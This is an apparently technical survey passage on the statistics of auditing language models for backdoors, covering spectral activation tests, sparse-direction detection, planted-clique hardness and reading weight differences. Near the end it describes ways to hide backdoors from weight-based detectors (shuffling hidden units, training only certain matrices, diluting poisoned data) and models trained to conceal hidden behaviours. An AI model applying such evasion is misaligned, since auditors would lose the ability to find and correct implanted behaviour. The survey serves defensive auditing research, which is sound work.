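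How much an auditor gains from choosing prompts depends on how many possible triggers each prompt can test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied this for reinforcement-learning policies, which choose actions in an environment, in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*. Suppose a policy has one of M equally likely hidden behaviours, and a query in any one situation could reveal at most b of them. After n queries, the auditor's chance of identifying the right behaviour is at most (nb + 1)/M. With M = 1,024 and b = 1, a 90% chance of success takes at least 921 queries.

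Noisy observations further increase the number of samples needed. If the auditor sees only random samples of the policy's actions, detecting a hidden trigger among M candidates takes on the order of M/β samples, where β measures the information in each sample taken at the trigger. For a Gaussian shift of s standard deviations in a known direction, β is s²/2. With s = 0.2 and 20 candidates, this comes to 1,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

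An audit can take few queries even when there are many possible behaviours, provided each answer rules out many of them. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, an agent takes one of 3,432 equally short routes across an 8-by-8 grid, and the auditor can identify the route with 14 queries by following the agent's moves. Spillover could similarly help an auditor find a backdoor. If one prompt about a topic could reveal any of 50 related triggers, the lower bound for 1,024 candidates would fall from 921 queries to 19.

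## How do real activations change the calculation?

The thresholds so far assume that noise has the same variance in every direction, that samples are independent, and that no sample is far larger than the rest. Real activations break all three assumptions. An auditor can correct for uneven noise by measuring it on a clean model, but errors in that measurement raise the threshold.

### Loud and quiet directions

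Some coordinates of an activation vary far more than others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a value of 2,622 in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. Such values appear in only two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest value had a standard deviation of 141, compared with 0.3 for a value of median size. By these figures, the two coordinates account for more than 90% of the total variance at those tokens.

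The unevenness depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance there. Models without such large values need hundreds of directions at every depth.

An auditor can avoid some of this by choosing where to read the activations. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), the outliers in layer outputs fade in the final layers and occur mostly on start tokens and tokens with little meaning. But in Mistral-7B and several other models, Sun and colleagues also found them on punctuation and on words such as "and", so reading at the last token of a prompt doesn't always avoid them. Suppose 1% of the prompts given to a clean model end on a token with a value of 1,000 in a coordinate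 whose usual standard deviation is 0.5. The formula for rare firing then gives a spike strength of about 40,000.

Leaving the coordinates with massive activations out of the analysis probably loses little information. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, the model was ruined, but when they replaced them with their averages, it performed as well as before. Their variation therefore seems to carry little information about behaviour. Sun and colleagues also prevented massive activations by training models with explicit bias terms in attention. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that small models still developed them when given a separate, protected channel for their output.

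The remaining noise is also uneven across directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that, in a Llama model, a single layer's contribution to the activation is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) measured activation covariances in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. For ranks between 100 and 800, they fitted a power law in which the j-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−α). If this law held at every rank with α = 1, the highest-variance direction of 4,096 would have 4,096 times the variance of the lowest.

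Liu and colleagues also found that models trained to the same loss with different batch sizes had clearly different spectra. An auditor therefore can't assume that another model of similar quality has the same noise.

### Whitening

Detection depends on the planted variance relative to the clean variance in the same direction. Suppose the clean variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and an implant adds a variance of 1 to one of them. The table gives the result for each case, calculated from the earlier formulas with d = 4,096. The last row is for a different implant, which shifts every activation by one unit.

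| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean variance | 4 | 0.25 |
| Variance with the implant | 5 | 1.25 |
| Spike strength h | 0.25 | 4 |
| Prompts at the spectral threshold, v unknown | 65,536 | 256 |
| Prompts to detect a constant shift of 1, v known | 35 | 3 |

An auditor who looked only at raw variance would miss the easy case, an implant in the quiet direction. The implant multiplies that direction's variance by five, but the loud direction still has more variance, so the auditor would find it more suspicious.

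Whitening corrects this. If the clean activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, the auditor replaces each activation x with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The noise then has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. An implant that adds variance τ² along v becomes a spike of strength

h = τ² · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

When v is an eigenvector of Σ, h is the planted variance divided by the noise variance along v, as in the table. Otherwise h is larger than that ratio, because the auditor can use the other directions to predict part of the noise along v and subtract it. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is not enough, because it leaves the coordinates correlated.

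Based on Sun and colleagues' figures for LLaMA2-7B, an auditor would need about 170,000 prompts to detect a constant shift of one unit in the coordinate that varies most, but only one prompt to detect the same shift in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3.

### How many samples is a prompt worth?

A prompt of 500 tokens yields 500 activations, but they all come from text with the same topic, language and style. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the correlation between activations at different positions of the same text in five open models. The correlation was generally stronger in deeper layers. As the distance between tokens grew, it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation.

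If the activations at any two tokens in a prompt have correlation ρ, an average over T tokens is as precise as an average over T/(1 + (T − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, a 500-token prompt is equivalent to about 9.8 independent tokens, and a prompt of any length is equivalent to fewer than 10. A thousand 500-token prompts contain 500,000 tokens but have an effective sample size of about 9,800.

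Correlation between tokens reduces the effective sample size less for estimates of variance. A correction by Efron, which *Addressing the Between-Group Comparison Problem* (2021) applies to brain scans, replaces ρ with the mean squared correlation, so the same 500 tokens would count as about 83 independent samples. If correlations instead decay exponentially over about τ tokens, *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) puts the effective number of samples at roughly T/τ. This estimate is too high for activations whose correlation never falls to zero.

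Putting any of these numbers into the spectral threshold would be risky. *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples* finds that treating correlated samples as a smaller number of independent ones works only when there are more than about ten samples per dimension, or about 41,000 samples at d = 4,096.

Correlated samples can also produce false alarms. *Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components* (Ding and Yang, 2019) proved that strong correlation between samples can push eigenvalues out of the noise band, just as a planted direction does. Suppose 100 of an auditor's 4,096 samples are tokens from one document, with a correlation of 0.1 between them in every direction, and the rest are independent. In a clean model, the largest eigenvalue would be about 12, well above the noise band's limit of 4 for independent samples. An implant with h =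 9.9 would produce the same eigenvalue.

Ding and Yang point out that eigenvectors can distinguish the two cases. Here, the auditor would find that the large eigenvalue comes almost entirely from one document, but a behaviour that was active only in that document would produce the same result.

It is safest to use one vector per prompt, either a single token's activation or an average over tokens. With ρ = 0.1, averaging 500 tokens cuts the noise variance to about a tenth. A shift present throughout the prompt then takes about a tenth as many prompts to detect, but a shift on a single token becomes 500 times smaller. Cagnetta and Acevedo removed the lasting correlation by subtracting each text's own average, but in an audit this would also remove any constant shift.

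Many studies of activation spectra count tokens as samples. *NerVE* (2026) explicitly treats each token as independent, and Liu and colleagues pool all token positions. This is reasonable for describing the shape of a spectrum, but it would make the p-values in a significance test far too small.

### One unusual prompt can look like an implant

In the LLaMA2-7B layer that contained the value of 2,622, the top 1% of values started at 1.1 and the hundredth largest was 10.6. If the values were Gaussian with the same median size, the top 1% would start at 0.76. Part of this excess arises because some coordinates typically have larger values than others, which whitening would correct. Whitening does not remove prompts that are unusual as a whole.

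With 1,000 prompts and d = 4,096, the largest eigenvalue in pure noise is about 9.1. A single whitened activation three times as long as the others raises that eigenvalue to about 38. An implant would need a strength of about h = 33 to do the same.

The spiked-model theorems assume conditions that largely exclude such prompts. They require a finite fourth moment, which limits how often extreme values occur. They also assume that activations are linear mixtures of independent variables, which in high dimensions makes all the whitened activations nearly equal in length. Real whitened activations may not be.

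One remedy is to rescale every whitened activation to the same length before computing the covariance. Rescaling discards the original lengths, which the auditor needs to detect a strong behaviour that fires rarely, so it makes sense to check them separately.

### What it costs to learn the noise

An auditor rarely knows Σ and has to estimate it from a reference model. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, worked out how this changes the threshold. The test has three steps:

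1. Compute the sample covariance S₁ of the suspect's activations.
2. Compute the sample covariance S₂ of the reference model's activations, on separate prompts.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue of S₂⁻¹S₁, which statisticians call a Fisher matrix.

This eigenvalue is the largest ratio of suspect variance to reference variance in any direction. Whitening both samples would leave it unchanged, so the auditor doesn't need a separate whitening step.

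Write c for d divided by the number of suspect prompts, and y for d divided by the number of reference prompts. Wang and Yao proved that, in the limit of large samples and dimensions, a planted direction pushes an eigenvalue above the noise band only if

1 + h > (1 + √(c + y − cy))/(1 − y)

When there are as many suspect prompts as dimensions, this simplifies to h > (1 + y)/(1 − y). The table shows the smallest detectable h for d = 4,096, calculated from the theorem. The last row gives the limit as c approaches zero.

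| Suspect prompts | 8,192 reference prompts | 40,960 reference prompts | 409,600 reference prompts | Noise fully known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4,096 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 40,960 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0 |

The threshold rises because the reference sample underestimates the noise in some directions, and dividing by too small a variance gives a large ratio. With 8,192 reference prompts, the test can't reliably detect an implant weaker than h = 2.4, however many prompts the auditor runs through the suspect model. Running more reference prompts is worthwhile because they need no labels and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base model.

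The cut-off also has to change, because the noise band now ends at the square of the right-hand side of the formula. With 4,096 suspect prompts and 40,960 reference prompts, the band ends at 4.9. An auditor who treated the estimated noise as exact would expect the band to end at 4.0 and flag nearly every clean model.

The method breaks down as the number of reference prompts falls toward the number of dimensions, 4,096. With 5,000 reference prompts, h has to exceed 10. With fewer than 4,096, S₂ has no inverse. A sample of 1,000 reference prompts has no variance in 3,096 directions. The suspect's activations vary in those directions, so the variance ratio is infinite whether or not there is an implant.

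An auditor in this position could add a small constant to every eigenvalue of S₂, or keep only the leading directions of the reference sample. Wang and Yao's threshold no longer applies after either change, so the auditor would have to set the cut-off using tests on clean models. Keeping only the leading directions could also miss an implant in a low-variance direction, where it would otherwise be easiest to detect.

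Wang and Yao assume that a clean suspect has exactly the same covariance as the reference model, but harmless fine-tuning would change it. In *Inference on testing the number of spikes*, Wang and Jiang (2024) allow the ratio of the two variances to differ between directions even without an implant. They test whether the number of spikes equals a given figure, which an auditor could set to the number found in harmless fine-tunes. The test still needs more reference prompts than dimensions, and the auditor has to know how the ordinary ratios are distributed.

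The tests in both papers also assume independent samples. Running the same prompts through both models produces paired activations, so an auditor who does this would apply the tests to the differences within each pair, using differences from a harmless fine-tune on other prompts as the reference.

### Knowing only how uneven the noise is

An auditor may know how widely the noise variances are spread without knowing which directions are noisiest. The auditor then cannot whiten the activations, and the noisiest directions determine the upper edge of the band. An implant in a less noisy direction can multiply the variance there and still leave the largest eigenvalue unchanged.

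Dobriban (2016), in *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations*, developed tests for this case that use all the eigenvalues. Each test sums φ(λⱼ) over the sample eigenvalues λⱼ, with the function φ chosen to best separate clean data from data with a spike. Dobriban proved that the best φ solves an integral equation and gave an algorithm for computing it. In simulations with widely spread noise eigenvalues, the tests had substantial power against spikes that a test using only the largest eigenvalue had little chance of detecting.

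A simple example suggests why the spread helps. Suppose half of the noise directions have variance 1 and half have variance 100. With enough prompts, the sample eigenvalues form two separate groups. An implant that raises the variance of one direction from 1 to 20 puts an eigenvalue in the gap between them, where a suitable φ can detect it.

The earlier proof that no test is reliable below the spectral threshold doesn't apply here, because it assumes equal noise in every direction.

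The auditor must know the noise spectrum or estimate it. Dobriban's method can handle an unknown overall scale but not an unknown shape, and Dobriban warns that tests which wrongly assume equal variances can produce false discoveries. This is a serious limitation for language models, because harmless fine-tuning may change thousands of eigenvalues slightly, and a statistic that sums these changes could be large enough to suggest an implant where there is none. The theory also assumes independent samples and a fourth moment that matches the Gaussian one.

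### Random-matrix studies of language models

Several recent studies compare activation spectra with the Marchenko–Pastur noise band. In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison to detect hallucinations, or answers that a model makes up. They collected activations from several layers over a sliding window of tokens and computed features such as the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. They then trained a small recurrent network on labelled examples to classify the answers. The network achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

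This is evidence that the features are useful, but it doesn't test the noise model, because a trained classifier can learn from distance to any fixed reference curve, whether or not noise follows that curve. Ettori and colleagues argue that the law applies because normalisation layers centre and rescale the activations, which leaves them only weakly correlated across dimensions. But normalising a vector's size doesn't make the variance equal in all directions, and massive activations occur in models that have these layers. The tokens in a window are also consecutive, so they are far from independent.

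Their own finding that hallucinated answers had larger leading eigenvalues fits poorly with the idea that hallucinating models drift towards noise. The classifier may also partly detect the mismatch between question and passage, because the answers labelled "hallucinated" were responses to questions unrelated to the passage.

*EigenTrack* also misstates the detection threshold. It compares the extra variance alone with σ²(1 + √c), where σ² is the noise variance, but that threshold applies to the total variance. The error shouldn't affect the reported accuracy, because the features the paper describes don't depend on the threshold. However, an auditor who copied the formula would overestimate the signal needed.

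In the thesis *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori (2026) models activations as roughly Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, but acknowledges that trained activations rarely follow the pure Marchenko–Pastur law. In a second thesis, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) compresses models by keeping only the directions above the edge of the noise band. The method removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, while average accuracy rose by 1.8%. It sets the noise variance from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, chosen to give the best trade-off between size and accuracy. A cut-off chosen this way can work well for compression without a known false-positive rate.

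Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, are more careful about what the theory can support. They call its noise edge an idealised reference and note that the real covariance is generally uneven. They studied a gate that stops a model from paying excessive attention to its first token, using 16 texts of 512 tokens in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. After standardising each coordinate, they compared the spectrum before and after the gate with the same theoretical edge, and found that the gate reduced the share of variance above it. This comparison requires only a fixed threshold, but an auditor needs to know how often a clean model crosses the edge.

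None of these studies set out to measure that rate. The simplest way to find it is to take the null distribution from real activations, as *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* does for a different purpose. That paper counts a layer as partly cancelling the previous layer's contribution when the cosine between their contributions is below −0.1. For independent vectors with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.016, so −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. The measured cosines between contributions on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts the same cut-off at only three standard deviations.

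## Does it help if the direction is sparse or comes from a known list?

An auditor who doesn't know the planted direction v may still have a list of candidates, or reason to think that v has only a few nonzero coordinates. Both kinds of knowledge reduce the number of prompts needed, but the best test for sparse directions requires a search that no computer could finish. The calculations below assume d = 4,096 and noise of variance 1 in every direction.

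### Scanning a list of candidates

Candidate directions can come from a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. The network learns these directions, called features, during training. There can be many more features than activation dimensions, for example 65,536 features for 4,096 dimensions.

To scan the list for a constant shift, the auditor subtracts the clean average activation from the suspect's average and measures how far the difference lies along each candidate. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole scan at 5%, the auditor tests each of the 65,536 candidates at a rate of 5%/65,536, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 4.81 standard errors. For 90% power, δ√n has to be 4.81 + 1.28 = 6.09, which takes 149 prompts at δ = 0.5.

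The table gives the calculated number of prompts needed for lists of different lengths, at 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The last column is for the random-sign shift from the earlier example, which changes only the variance.

| Candidates M | Constant shift, δ = 0.5 | Random-sign shift, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (v known) | 35 | 340 |
| 4,096 | 122 | 1,200 |
| 65,536 | 149 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 175 | 1,700 |
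| No list (v unknown) | 1,090 | 90,000 |

The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of M, the length of the list, because large chance deviations are so rare in Gaussian noise. A list of 65,536 candidates cuts the number of prompts by a factor of more than 60 for the random-sign shift, compared with about 7 for the constant shift.

The auditor has to train the autoencoder on separate activations from the ones they test, because otherwise its features will partly fit the noise. An autoencoder trained on a clean model avoids this problem but may have no feature for a behaviour that the clean model lacks.

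### When no candidate matches exactly

If the best candidate has a squared overlap of q with v, the scan needs about 1/q times as many prompts, as with a single approximate direction. It takes about 300 prompts at q = 0.5 and about 600 at q = 0.25. Below q = 0.14 (a cosine of 0.37), testing the length of the average shift works better than scanning the list. A poor match raises the number of prompts more for the random-sign shift, because the extra variance along the candidate is hq and the number of prompts grows roughly as 1/q². At q = 0.5, the number rises from 1,400 to about 5,200.

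A long list can still lack a good match for v. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to v typically has a cosine of about 0.07, and a scan that relied on that direction would need about 33,000 prompts. The list helps only if its features reflect how the model represents the planted behaviour, and we can't tell from these formulas whether they do.

The auditor can guard against a bad list by running both the scan and the unrestricted test, each with a 2.5% false-positive rate. The scan then needs 155 prompts instead of 149, and the unrestricted test needs about 1,200 instead of 1,090. If the auditor whitens the activations, they have to multiply each candidate by Σ^(−1/2), because whitening changes the direction of the implant too.

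### Directions with few nonzero coordinates

A direction is k-sparse if at most k of its d coordinates are nonzero. Directions found in language models usually mix thousands of coordinates, but an edit to a few coordinates would be sparse. The theory for sparse directions also applies if v combines a few directions from any fixed set of d perpendicular ones. It doesn't apply directly to autoencoder features, which can't all be perpendicular when there are more of them than dimensions. Whitening also mixes coordinates, so a sparse direction usually stops being sparse.

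If the implant adds a constant shift, sparsity is easy to exploit. The best k coordinates are those with the k largest entries in the average shift, which the auditor can find by sorting.

Variance is harder because it depends on how coordinates vary together. For each set of k coordinates, the auditor would take the corresponding k-by-k block of the sample covariance matrix and find its largest eigenvalue, then keep the highest value over all sets. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, analysed this test as a scan of a very long list of directions. Within each set, checking 9^k well-spread directions is enough to bound the largest variance to within a factor of 2. The logarithm of the number of directions across all sets is about k ln(9ed/k), or 140 for k = 16, so scanning them all adds only moderately to the number of prompts.

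In a second paper, *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013), Berthet and Rigollet proved that exhaustive search detects an implant once h is of order √(k log d/n), and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor when k is below about √d. At k = 16 and h = 1, exhaustive search needs about 130 prompts, ignoring constants. But it would have to check 3 × 10⁴⁴ sets of 16 coordinates, which would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ years at a billion billion sets per second.

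The efficient method in the same paper replaces the sparse vector u with a matrix Z that stands in for uuᵀ, and limits the sum of Z's absolute entries to k. This makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which takes roughly 10¹⁴ steps to solve at this size. The method detects h of order k√(log d/n), so it needs about 2,100 prompts in the example.

Verzelen and Arias-Castro show that a much simpler test, which checks whether any single coordinate varies too much, achieves the same rate. If v's nonzero coordinates are equally large, the variance of each one increases by only h/k. Detecting such a small increase takes on the order of (k/h)² prompts, times log d because there are d coordinates to check.

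| Nonzero coordinates k | Exhaustive search, k ln d | Efficient sparse methods, k² ln d | Spectral test, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 133 | 2,129 | 4,096 |
| 64 | 532 | 34,070 | 4,096 |

The table takes h = 1 and ignores constants. It suggests that the efficient sparse methods beat the ordinary spectral test only when v has fewer than about 22 nonzero coordinates, while exhaustive search would help with up to several hundred.

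The constants matter in practice. By direct calculation, again with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the single-coordinate test needs about 5,100 prompts at k = 16, compared with about 6,100 for the spectral test. At k = 4 it needs only about 600. Berthet and Rigollet's theorems guarantee error rates below 5% only from about 51,000 prompts for exhaustive search and 2.8 million for the convex method. Such guarantees are usually very conservative, but they show that the 130 and 2,100 above describe how the required number of prompts grows, not how many an audit would need.

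Sparsity helps much less if the auditor doesn't know the noise covariance. Verzelen and Arias-Castro studied two equally common clusters whose centres differ in only a few coordinates (k of them), which is a sparse version of the random-sign shift. The number of prompts their fast tests need grows as k⁴ when the covariance is unknown, instead of k² when it is known. For k = 16 and centres one standard deviation apart, that means about 430,000 prompts instead of 2,100, ignoring constants.

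### The planted clique problem

With 1,000 prompts, k = 16 and h = 1, the rates suggest that the data contain enough information to reveal the implant, but that no known practical test can detect it. Researchers call this a statistical–computational gap. Exhaustive search over sparse directions is NP-complete in the worst case, but an auditor's matrix is mostly random noise and may be easier to search. Berthet and Rigollet therefore linked the gap to a problem about random graphs.

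A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to each other. In the planted clique problem, a coin flip decides whether each pair is joined, and then someone may pick a group of vertices and join them all. The task is to tell whether they did. With a million vertices, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 members, so exhaustive search could detect a planted clique of 100. The known efficient algorithms work only when the clique's size is on the order of the square root of the number of vertices, here 1,000.

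Berthet and Rigollet convert a graph into data that look like an audit:

1. Choose n vertices at random to stand for prompts and a separate group to stand for coordinates.
2. Make a table with +1 where an edge joins a prompt to a coordinate and −1 where there is none.
3. Add coordinates filled with coin flips until there are d, then shuffle the table.
4. Multiply all the entries for each prompt by a random sign.

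Without a planted clique, the table is pure noise. With one, the clique's coordinates all have the same sign on every prompt in the clique, so they vary together and create extra variance along a sparse direction. An efficient test for sparse directions would therefore also detect the clique. If the test needed a signal of only √(k^α/n) for some α below 2, it would find cliques of a size that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can detect.

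The theorem doesn't rule out a fast test for k = 16 and d = 4,096. It describes what happens as the problem grows, with k growing at least as fast as some power of n. If k stays at 16, even exhaustive search counts as efficient in this theory, because it takes about d¹⁶ steps. The theorem also requires fewer prompts than dimensions, and it applies only to tests that work for a broad class of distributions, not just Gaussian ones.

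### What supports the conjecture in 2026

Nobody has proved that planted clique is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) describes two main kinds of evidence that such problems are hard. The first is reductions, which show that an efficient solution to one problem would also solve another that nobody has solved efficiently despite attempts. The second is proofs that particular classes of algorithms fail.

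For planted clique, the second kind of evidence covers several classes of algorithms, including some Markov chain methods and hierarchies of convex relaxations. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, September 2026) reported that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. The paper's algorithms reduce the constant in front of the square root. In a graph with a million vertices, they would find a clique of about 330 vertices in roughly 10¹⁴ steps and one of about 110 in roughly 10²², ignoring lower-order factors.

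The low-degree conjecture, a more general way of predicting which problems are hard, has held up less well. A low-degree test adds up products of a few data entries at a time. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) summarises the conjecture as the belief that, for a certain class of problems, all polynomial-time algorithms fail whenever these tests fail. Hopkins's precise 2018 version requires the problem to be symmetric and to tolerate some noise.

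*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) disproves a version of the low-degree conjecture that also predicts longer running times. It constructs a problem on which polynomial tests fail completely, even at very high degree, but which an algorithm only somewhat slower than polynomial time can solve. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes the standard version. In Mao's random graphs, any small set of edges is distributed exactly like coin flips, yet a fast algebraic test recognises the graphs even after a small share of the edges are randomised.

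Both papers use error-correcting codes to build hidden algebraic structure into the data, and neither gives a fast algorithm for planted clique or sparse directions. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure, but finding a natural way to do so is an open problem. Buhai and colleagues still accept the failure of low-degree tests as evidence of hardness, and Li calls the low-degree framework highly valuable despite the counterexamples. The case for a gap in sparse detection is weaker than in 2024, and it now depends more on the reduction from planted clique.

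In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture, different from planted clique, about how long some problems take to solve. The company published the argument with a computer-checkable version, and outside experts were still examining it late that month (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The following month, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) still relied partly on the planted clique conjecture for a public-key encryption scheme.

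### Tampering that no test can detect

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some restricted classes of neural network, a trainer can tamper with a model in a way that nobody can reliably detect, even with the full weights and unlimited computing power. More prompts wouldn't help, because the weights already determine every activation.

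The theorem has three restrictions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers, taken together, can neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Language models roughly meet the third condition, since their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They don't meet the first, because their input layer is a learned table of vectors. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the second. The result concerns networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't cover a fine-tune whose original weights the auditor has. The tampering lets the trainer find different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which is very different from planting a hidden tendency to give harmful advice.

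Bogdanov and colleagues explain other limits of earlier theorems. The first constructions that withstood inspection of the weights covered only networks with one hidden layer, and were undetectable only to efficient algorithms. A later one extends to some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even the honestly trained models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. A 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers assumes that sparse directions are hard to find, so a fast enough test for them would undermine it.

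## Does reading the weights avoid the limit?

An auditor who has the weights of both the suspect model and its base model can subtract the base weights from the suspect model's weights to get the exact change, ΔW. This requires no prompts, so the limits on the number of prompts don't apply.

Take the rank-one adapter described earlier, which adds baᵀ to a weight matrix. Recovering b from activations can take thousands of prompts. From the weights, it takes a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of strength:

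ΔW = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along wᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The rank-one adapter has only one piece, and its u₁ lies exactly along b.

A test on the weights needs a null hypothesis that accounts for harmless fine-tuning, which also leaves a few strong directions in ΔW. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, trains an adapter BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. The adapter's rank is at most r whatever it has learned, so a low-rank change is not evidence of a planted direction.

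An auditor who reads the weights is limited by the number of harmless fine-tunes available for comparison rather than the number of prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1% of harmless fine-tunes, the auditor has to test about 300 without a single false positive. Most of the experiments below used far fewer.

### A critical rank

In a June 2026 preprint, Gupta proposes separating harmful from harmless fine-tunes by how widely the weight change ΔW is spread. Gupta models ΔW for one layer as the sum of a diffuse part, with independent random entries of equal variance, and a signal of rank r. The rows of ΔW correspond to prompts, and the same spectral threshold applies. In a matrix with p rows and q columns, where q is at most p, a signal direction stands out if its strength θ, the counterpart of h, exceeds √γ, with γ = q/p.

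If the signal has total strength τ, divided equally among r directions, each direction has strength τ/r. The signal is then visible only if r is below the critical rank

r* = τ/√γ

In a typical model with seven billion parameters, τ = 16 gives a critical rank of 16 in a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix and about 26 in a feed-forward matrix with 11,008 rows. A rank-one signal of this strength would be visible in both matrices, but a signal with the same energy (sum of squared entries) spread evenly over 30 directions would not be visible in either.

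The mathematics follows from known theorems, but it can identify harmful models only if harmless updates of equal energy are more spread out than harmful ones. Gupta states this as an untested assumption, and the preprint is a proposal without experiments. The assumption is hard to satisfy because, in the square matrix, one direction crosses the threshold once its energy reaches 1/4,096 of the diffuse part's, so a harmless fine-tune would have to keep everything it learns below that level. Gupta also cites work showing that fine-tuning in general has a low intrinsic dimension, which is evidence against the assumption.

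The theory applies only to full fine-tuning, where every weight can change. A LoRA adapter has a fixed rank and no diffuse part for a signal to stand out from. To test the assumption, researchers would need to compare a harmful and a harmless full fine-tune, made with the same recipe, at equal energy.

### Reading the behaviour from the difference

Several experiments use the strongest directions of ΔW without assuming that only harmful fine-tunes have them. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used these directions to monitor incoming prompts. From each layer, they took the 20 strongest output directions of each of the two matrices that write the attention and feed-forward results into the activation. They ran ordinary chat prompts through the model and recorded the highest and lowest cosine between each direction and any token's activation. The monitor flags a later prompt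 if any of its cosines falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1.04%. It was more reliable on LoRA models than on full fine-tunes.

The method needs ordinary prompts only to set the ranges. After n − 1 of them, the next benign prompt has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 256,000 prompts. The actual rate is usually lower because one prompt can cause false alarms on several directions at once.

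In one of the poisoned models, principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained only 10. A direction taken from the weights separated them cleanly. The monitor can flag a triggered prompt only if it is run on one, so the coverage bound still applies to an auditor who uses it before deployment.

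The auditor can learn about a backdoor without triggering it by translating the directions into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for their Qwen3.5-4B backdoors by computing which tokens the base model would favour if its activation moved along each direction, with a correction for what later layers do to it. In 11 of 12 settings, a word associated with the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. For the whale backdoor, a whale word ranked first with or without the training penalty that hid the backdoor from the Activation Difference Lens.

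Two other modifications did hide the whales. Shuffling and rescaling the model's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged but makes ΔW look like noise, and this lowered the highest-ranked whale word to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the activation, which the method doesn't inspect, lowered it to 261st. An auditor could probably undo the shuffling by matching each hidden unit to the most similar one in the base model, since fine-tuning changes most units only slightly.

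The poisoned examples for these backdoors also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if an attacker hides a few poisoned examples in a large legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data.

An auditor can also run a model that keeps only the strongest directions in its adapter. AuditBench contains 56 models, each trained through adapters to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit it. Most of the adapter matrices have one dominant direction. In one experiment, researchers reduced every matrix to its strongest rank-one component and asked the resulting models 15 questions designed to elicit a confession. An agent based on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour. Its success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents and 18% to 38% for those trained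 on chat transcripts.

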